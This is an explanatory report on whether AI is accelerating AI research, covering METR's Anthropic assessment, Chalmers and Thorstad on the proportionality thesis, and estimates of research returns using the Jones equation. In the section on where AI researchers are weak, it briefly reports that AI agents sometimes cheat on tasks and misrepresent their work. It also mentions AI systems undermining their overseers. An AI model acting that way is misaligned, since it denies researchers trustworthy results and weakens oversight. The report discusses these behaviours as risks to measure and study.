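METR later ran a larger trial, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data among its work on measuring the acceleration of AI research. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the margin of error for each group included no effect. METR thought these figures were too low because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Such trials may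 be getting harder to run as their results become more important.

### The speed of progress inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the fourth measure most closely. METR spent 11 weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

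METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion. The main one comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

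When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The difference between the two figures matters because a 40% speed-up is much easier to explain without AI than a doubling.

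The acceleration may not all come from AI, since progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI was doing very little AI research then. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the new acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

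If progress has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood's exchange rate gives the same speedup for researchers who work four times as fast. On Anthropic's exchange rate, they would have to work more than 20 times as fast, far more than even the staff survey suggests. Either AI's contribution is smaller than METR thinks, or Anthropic's estimate of how much productivity it takes to double progress was much too high. The second seems more likely, but the 80% figure is a guess and the doubling is uncertain, so we can't tell from these numbers.

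Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that the results for public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

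In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of the report that it might already have passed that point, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

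Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state where the redactions affected them, so Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions. But outside readers cannot check how METR reached them from the evidence.

### Where AI researchers are still weak

Choosing what to work on is the least automated part of research. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August, even though every other kind of work had grown. The agents may be bad at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves.

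Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April.

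These were moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so doing better than the researcher was easier than it sounds. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is evidence that models can learn judgement, but not that they have better judgement than researchers. Deciding on the next step in an investigation is also much easier than deciding which investigation is worth a year's work.

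AI systems also struggle with hard debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of the research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. Yet Claude has succeeded at the same general kind of work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, a job that would normally take two or three days. Crashes are obvious, so Claude could test one setting after another until they stopped. Bugs that let training finish but produce a slightly worse model are much harder, probably because they have no such obvious sign.

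Work that looks right but isn't may be an especially serious problem when AI agents do research. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. Users of ordinary software soon notice a broken feature, but a false research result can send a team in the wrong direction for weeks. People therefore have to check the agents' work, which takes up some of the time the agents saved. Automated review helps only in part. Anthropic estimates that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

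### Proposals for standard measures

Anthropic's 26% is the share of work in which people only supervise, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of a certain length. Comparing them therefore doesn't show which company has automated more of its research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, proposed a common set of measures to fix this. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of people. Another is how researchers divide their time, which would show whether they have moved from doing experiments to supervising them. The paper also proposed recording incidents in which AI systems undermine the work or the people overseeing it, because faster research combined with weaker oversight is more dangerous than either alone.

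Anthropic's own proposal in September includes similar measures: how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Cunningham and colleagues want a more direct measure, the share of technical advances that AI produces. This would be the most useful number on any of these lists, because a company could write ten times as much code without making one extra discovery. It is also the hardest to define. If a person suggests a vague idea, an agent turns it into 50 experiments, and the person notices that one worked, it is not obvious who made the advance.

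When publication is voluntary, each company can choose its own definitions and stop publishing when the numbers become embarrassing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors. OpenAI also supports requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Confidential reports to auditors would avoid some of the trouble METR had at Anthropic, because a company has less reason to withhold a number that its competitors won't see.

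## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can keep rising

Even if AI systems come to do most AI research, there will be a feedback loop only if improving a system also makes it better at that research. This second premise has held so far. As the Claude models improved in general, they also became far better at speeding up the code that trains a small AI system. But companies train their models heavily on programming, so general ability and this skill would probably have risen together for a while anyway. An intelligence explosion requires the connection to last through many rounds of improvement.

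### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades more, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

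The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy is still only as clever as the original. Developers can improve the results of machine learning by using a better algorithm or training for longer. Today's systems are made this way, so the step looks sound.

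The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument made precise:

1. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its maker AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ.
2. If a system is at least δ more intelligent than its maker, it can design a successor at least δ more intelligent than any its maker could design.
3. So AI₁ can make AI₂, AI₂ can make AI₃, and so on, each at least δ above the last.
4. Enough steps of δ add up to AI++.

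If δ is a percentage, the fourth step is simple arithmetic. For example, if AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough to reach it.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and admits that it might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would then shrink as in the toy example with g at 0.5, and intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

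Chalmers defends the thesis with one example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. He adds that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to reach AI++.

Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that "intelligence" names any single thing. His version needs only two abilities. Systems with more of the first, G, must be able to build systems with proportionately more G. The second, H, must be something people care about that rises when G does. For example, G could be programming and H scientific reasoning. This version fits AI companies better than the original because they can measure programming and train for it directly. It also shows that the argument separately assumes H will keep rising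 with G, since G could explode while H barely increased.

The argument would also fail if human designers were not yet good enough to start the process. John von Neumann had a similar threshold in mind in the late 1940s. Zhang and colleagues quote his remark that below a "critical size" machines can only build machines simpler than themselves, while above it the process "can become explosive". AI developers now build systems that beat them at many intellectual tasks, so they seem to have passed such a threshold. But von Neumann's threshold concerns only whether a machine can build a better one, while Chalmers's argument also depends on how much better the new machine is.

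### Thorstad's reply

In 2012 Chalmers replied to a symposium of commentaries on his paper, mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad (2024), also a philosopher, examined the thesis at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may reach the human level, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect growth to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.

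His example of the danger is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model published in 1960 fitted past growth well but was useless as a guide to how long the trend would last. It predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, whereas the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad thinks the Turing example has the same fault. It is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average, or that the machines he designed had any. These criticisms seem right, and they leave very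 little support for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's paper.

The objections matter less if the conclusion is more modest. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly produce dangerous changes.

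A reader of *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, asked why growth had to be "sustained". Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. That is a fair reply to someone who predicts AI++, but a weaker one to someone who predicts that five years of AI progress will fit into six months, because that takes far fewer than 49 generations and could still leave governments badly unprepared.

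### Body, environment and culture

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a different objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. He also argues that at present the environment limits people, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

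Chollet also observed, as quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that out of billions of human brains, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. This is weaker evidence that people can't do so than it appears, because billions of people had also lived without building an aeroplane before 1903, and those who finally built one relied on tools and knowledge left by others.

AI research also already happens in the kind of setting Chollet describes. A language model starts with much of human culture in its training data, and the company developing it provides programming tools, chips for experiments, earlier research results and human colleagues. Nobody is proposing to make AI more intelligent without such surroundings. The setting may also improve faster for machines than for people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AI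 systems can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn, whereas people have to compress it into speech and writing.

Brains do make a large difference within a given setting, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home still does not learn algebra. Chollet's claim about the bottleneck is harder to answer. If researchers are mostly waiting for chips and experiments, a much more intelligent researcher will have to wait too. This is an objection to the fourth premise, that nothing else holds the loop back, not the second.

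### A ranking is not a scale

Chalmers briefly addresses a further difficulty. If his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for another, such as the logarithm of the first. He answers that the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Ord takes the problem more seriously in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He points out that even if everybody agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how far apart they are.

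Chess, which has an agreed ranking, shows how much the choice of scale matters. Players have Elo ratings, which researchers also use for chess programs. Each 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten, if we ignore draws.

| Elo rating | Odds of beating a player rated 1,600 |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 2,400 | 100 to 1 |
| 2,800 | 1,000 to 1 |

If programs gain 50 points a year, their progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by their odds against a fixed opponent, which rise by a third every year.

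The proportionality thesis can be true on one of these scales and false on the other. If chess programs design their own successors, and each has 10% better odds of winning than its maker, the gains stay proportional on the odds scale. On the Elo scale, each gain is about 17 points, which is 0.8% of a rating of 2,000 but only 0.6% of a rating of 2,800, so the same programs show diminishing returns.

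This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go the survey measured performance in Elo, so the gains were exponential in terms of the odds of winning. But he is right that believers in an explosion have to say which measure they mean. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

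Some claims about AI progress don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. The claim that AI will make five years of advances in six months compares how long two routes take to reach the same systems, so it requires no units of intelligence. The claim that intelligence will become infinite by some date is also mostly independent of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential does depend on the scale, so a graph that curves upwards on one benchmark is poor evidence of an explosion unless there is a reason to prefer that benchmark's scale.

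The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, is an exception to the rule about infinity. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, and developers cut this chance from 8% to 6%, 4%, 2% and finally zero over four years. Its time horizon rises from about 8 hours to 11, 17 and 34 hours, and then becomes infinite, but only because its reliability on those tasks has reached 100%. Ord notes that such a system might still be uncreative, slow to learn from few examples or unable to go on learning after training. Another system could do much harder tasks with less computing power. An infinite time horizon would be a remarkable achievement in routine computer work, but it would not imply infinite intelligence, or even human-level intelligence in all areas.

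### More researchers or better ones

Most recent mathematical models avoid these problems by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. They assume that AI systems can do AI research as well as people, and they calculate the amount of AI labour by multiplying the stock of computing power by how efficiently the software uses it. Efficiency has natural units because researchers can count the chips needed for a given job.

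A drawback of such a model is that nothing in it becomes more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence, and presumably would if that brought greater gains. The commenter on Thorstad's paper who makes the best case for these models accepts the limitation, but thinks the strongest arguments for an explosion don't depend on measuring intelligence. According to those arguments, the cost of a year of research work could fall fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research, and a vast increase in intellectual labour would matter a great deal however intelligent each worker was.

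However, a lower bound of this kind holds only if the copies can do everything the human researchers did. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions adding up researchers as if they were interchangeable. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since a thousand students could run many experiments but might all miss the idea worth testing.

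His own model separates the two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done per chip on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. On the figures he uses, if AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies raises total research effort only about sixfold. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. The model is an improvement, but it includes only tasks that people can already do, so it cannot represent a researcher better than any person.

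A subtler problem is that copies of an excellent researcher may think alike. In a forum discussion of his paper with Davidson, Kirk-Giannini imagines duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading company. The copies would all start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, while a company that hired ordinary engineers instead would soon run out of the best candidates. A reader replied that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" where everyone had the same blind spot. Kirk-Giannini is surely right about the first few copies, and the reader agreed. Groupthink is a greater concern for a company with millions of copies, though it could train them differently or use several models.

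### Past the human level

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with groups of people, which avoids having to choose a scale. A superintelligent system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

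Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a theoretical measure of intelligence. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run, has the highest possible score. Intelligence in this sense can rise well past the human level, but it has an upper limit. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide.

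They describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI. Only the last depends on the second premise. If that premise were false, an intelligence explosion would be unlikely, but AI could still pass the human level by the other three paths.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of systems. Digital systems can run faster, hold more in memory, copy themselves and pool what they learn, and all of these advantages grow with computing power. Chalmers had similarly argued that it would be surprising if evolution had just reached the upper limit of intelligence. But speed, memory and copying mostly increase the amount of thinking and don't guarantee that it gets better, so the doubt about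 Radford and the students applies here.

Mathematics now provides some evidence of better thinking. In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November another AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed it, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Many able people had worked on these questions for years, so adding more researchers like them had not been enough. But a computer can check a finished proof, and no such check exists for choosing what to research. Ord suspects that performance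 may level off on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power.

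## Whether better AI outruns diminishing returns

Even if better AI systems keep getting better at AI research, an explosion still requires the third premise, that the gain from each improvement more than offsets the growing difficulty of the next. Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that better computers had never sped up chip design, because the designs kept getting harder, and economists have since measured that increase in difficulty.

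*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the pace of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. These counts are the number of researchers that research spending could have hired at the wages of highly educated workers, as an earlier working paper explains (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

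Other fields followed the same pattern. Research on better corn and soybean seed grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept rising by roughly 1.5% a year. Drug companies' research effort has grown ninefold since 1970, yet the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year shows little trend. The multiples depend on which research is included. Industry-wide measures of growth in chip research range from 8-fold to 26-fold, and including work on pesticides and herbicides cuts the figure for corn from 23-fold to about 5-fold.

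However, the third premise can hold even if new ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. That is about five doublings of the transistor count for each doubling of effort. In the American economy as a whole, each doubling of research effort came with only about 0.3 doublings of productivity.

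So research on chips had very good returns, yet progress never became explosive, because people did the research. Transistor counts rose about three million-fold over the period, while the research workforce grew only 18-fold. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 by imagining Intel engineers who ran on their own chips, and these figures show how far real engineers were from that position. The figure of five is probably too high for labour alone because research spending also pays for equipment, as Chan and colleagues point out.

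### The equation behind the debate

Nearly everyone who studies the third premise uses an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In the AI case it stands for software quality, for instance how little computing power a given task takes.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour at work.
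- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.
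- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ L^λ / A^β. This rate rises with labour, L, and falls as the level of technology, A, increases. For growth to stay steady, L^λ and A^β have to rise at the same rate, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Dividing the historical growth rate of technology by that of research effort gives an estimate of r, as in the chip example.

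Now let AI supply the labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so L = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls but never reaches zero.

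The weakest step is L = kA. It is natural when A measures the efficiency of running a model. But most estimates of r use the efficiency of training, where gains produce more capable researchers rather than more researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. If software quality had to double twice to double the effective workforce once, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If greater capability increased the effective workforce more than proportionally, an r below 1 might be enough.

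### What researchers have measured

The cleanest data come from chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies the past decade of progress in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. It converts gains in playing strength into savings of computing power, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency, and measures research effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers completed each day. It estimates r at 0.83, with a margin of error that includes 1. But tests per day measure computing power more than people, so the result is little evidence about a company whose research workforce grows while its stock of chips does not.

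Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed Bloom's data for the American economy. Research effort and productivity had both risen so steadily that 67 years of figures were worth about three independent ones for telling λ and β apart. The researchers could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes it had none, but the grounds for thinking so have to come from outside these data.

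In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. The computing power needed to train a system to a given level halved every 16 months in image recognition, about every 8 months in language models, and every 25 days in the video game Dota. They gave most weight to language models and, after allowing for improvements that the 8-month figure leaves out, estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months. A later study by Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r for computer vision.

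In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They then fitted the Jones equation to each field with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values. Tadepalli, whose model separates capability from efficiency, looked mainly at how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance was falling. Pooling four estimates, he put efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Because both rates compound, he divided the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second.

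| Source | Field | Method and data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Efficiency gains against tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several kinds of software | Efficiency doubling times against growth in researchers | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Training efficiency against research effort | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
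| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency against papers published | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training efficiency against papers published | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | Mainly running efficiency against company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90% range for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, also includes values below 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, r for efficiency came out above 1 in only 56% of cases.

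The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. They all use some version of the Jones equation, two cover the same field, and Davidson and Anson Ho each worked on two of them. A mistake in the shared approach would bias several estimates in the same direction.

The value of r also depends heavily on how progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, including 3-fold a year for pretraining alone and 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the first gives an r of about 1.3 and the second about 2.7. Tadepalli found that better knowledge of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than better knowledge of all his other inputs combined.

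### Tenfold faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out what an r above 1 would mean in practice. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
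3. For progress to become ten times as fast, the growth rate has to rise by a factor of 1.31 about eight and a half times over, which they round up to nine doublings.
4. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months through better software alone, so they give the first doubling that length. The next takes 3.4 months, then 2.6, and the ninth takes about two weeks.
5. The nine doublings add up to about 17 months.

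By then software quality has risen about 500-fold, and a year's progress at the present pace takes roughly five weeks.

If the series continued, it would reach infinity about two months later, at 19 months. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point, and the 17-month figure assumes that it doesn't fall in the first 17 months. The calculation is conservative in starting from today's pace, because a company that had just automated its research might begin with a far larger workforce than it has now.

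The λ estimate of 1.40 is harder to defend. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. The standard model, including Tadepalli's version, doesn't allow λ above 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. Bloom and colleagues mention that the economist Michael Kremer considered a λ above 1, on the grounds that people in a larger network benefit from one another's ideas. But a likelier explanation for the high estimate is that something else, most obviously computing power, was growing along with the number of papers, and the statistical fit attributed its effect to the researchers.

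How much this matters depends on the correction. The table shows how long the same nine doublings would take under other assumptions, with the first doubling still taking 4.5 months.

| Assumption | λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' averages | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| λ cut to 1, r unchanged | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 18% shorter | 21 months |
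| λ cut to 1, β unchanged | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1% longer | 42 months |
| Values from the chess program | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 6% longer | 52 months |

In the second row, progress still becomes ten times as fast, but only after about 23 months. In the third, it never accelerates. The second row seems the fairer correction, because when two series both grow steadily, the data determine the ratio of λ to β much more precisely than either number alone. Still, it is uncomfortable that an explosion can depend on one questionable parameter.

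In the bottom row, where r is 0.83, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet software quality still rises about 500-fold in under four and a half years. That assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months with no new chips, and that so much improvement is possible. If both hold, an r somewhat below 1 would prevent an intelligence explosion but still allow very large changes, and the speed at the start would matter at least as much as r. With the chess program's λ of 0.39, a workforce that suddenly grew 100-fold would make progress about six times as fast, and the pace would then decline slowly.

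### Why r may be lower than it looks

All the estimates for AI come from years when companies were rapidly buying chips. A software intelligence explosion would, by definition, happen without new chips. If some of the past gains depended on the added chips, the estimates of r are too high.

Ho and Whitfill's own alternative measure of r depends on what counts as research effort. They estimate that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold a year, while the efficiency of training language models rose about 3-fold a year. If only staff count as research effort, r is about 1.3. If computing power also counts, with a weight of two thirds to match its share of the budget, r falls to just under 1. Whether researchers could make do without more chips for their experiments is a separate dispute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got divergent answers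 from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. Suppose a new design saves half the computing power in a small training run and nine tenths of it in a run a thousand times bigger. If a company adopted the design and then only bought chips until its runs were that much bigger, its algorithms would seem to have become five times better in the meantime. The Transformer is a real example, with large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

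With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the faster rate gives an r of about 1.07 and the slower rate about 0.47. The slower rate is too pessimistic for a leading company, which could keep training at its present scale even if it never bought another chip. But the faster rate is probably too optimistic, because part of it came from moving to ever larger runs. The ideal measure would be how fast algorithms improve when training runs are already very large and stay the same size, but no company has yet been in that position for long.

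### Why it may be higher

The estimates based on training efficiency mostly measure pretraining, so they miss much of the progress developers have made after that stage. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single later improvement, such as better prompting or giving a model tools, often raised performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times. If such gains have been growing faster than the effort behind them, the true r is higher than the table suggests.

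Many improvements also have no obvious equivalent in computing power. Forethought's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation and adding a simple interface. It was far more useful than the original model, but nobody can say how many doublings of efficiency that improvement equals. Such gains may not all help AI research, though, since an automated researcher would benefit little from a better chat interface.

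Counting papers could bias the estimate of r in either direction. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors, which has much the same faults.) A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, the shortcuts between layers in a Transformer, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, a measure that covers only companies overstates the growth in effort and makes the estimate of r too low. A count of papers also misses engineers who train models but never publish. If their number has grown faster than the number of papers, the estimate of r is too high.

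Progress itself is not measured much better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume that it improved at a constant pace. They doubt this assumption, because progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. They also point out that economists developed the Jones equation for economies growing by a few per cent a year, whereas the research workforce could grow many times over within a few years in an intelligence explosion. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it may be most misleading when applied to an intelligence explosion, which is how people now use it.

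### Whether rising spending refutes the premise

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that existing data already show that better AI does not outrun diminishing returns. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He reasons that if AI were improving itself, each further improvement should take less human and computational effort, but it takes more. He concludes that this rising effort and the smooth trend in model performance amount to "fundamentally refuting the core mechanism" that Good and Bostrom described.

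The benchmark can't support that conclusion. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses scores about 25% and has at most 75 points left to gain. Five years of 16-point gains would add 80 points, so the gains had to shrink, however fast AI was improving. Points are also a poor measure of progress near the top of the scale. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of mistakes, and so does going from 90% to 95%, but the second step adds only half as many points.

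His spending figures are less damaging to the premise than he thinks. A rise from $52 billion to $250 billion is about 2.3 doublings. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, their efficiency doubled about eight times in those five years, which would put r above 3. That estimate is certainly too high, because a dollar buys more computing power every year, so real effort grew faster than spending. His sources include PitchBook and CB Insights, firms best known for tracking private investment, so it isn't clear that the totals measure research at all. But the calculation shows why rising costs alone don't refute the premise. Chip research also became much more expensive, yet each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the result.

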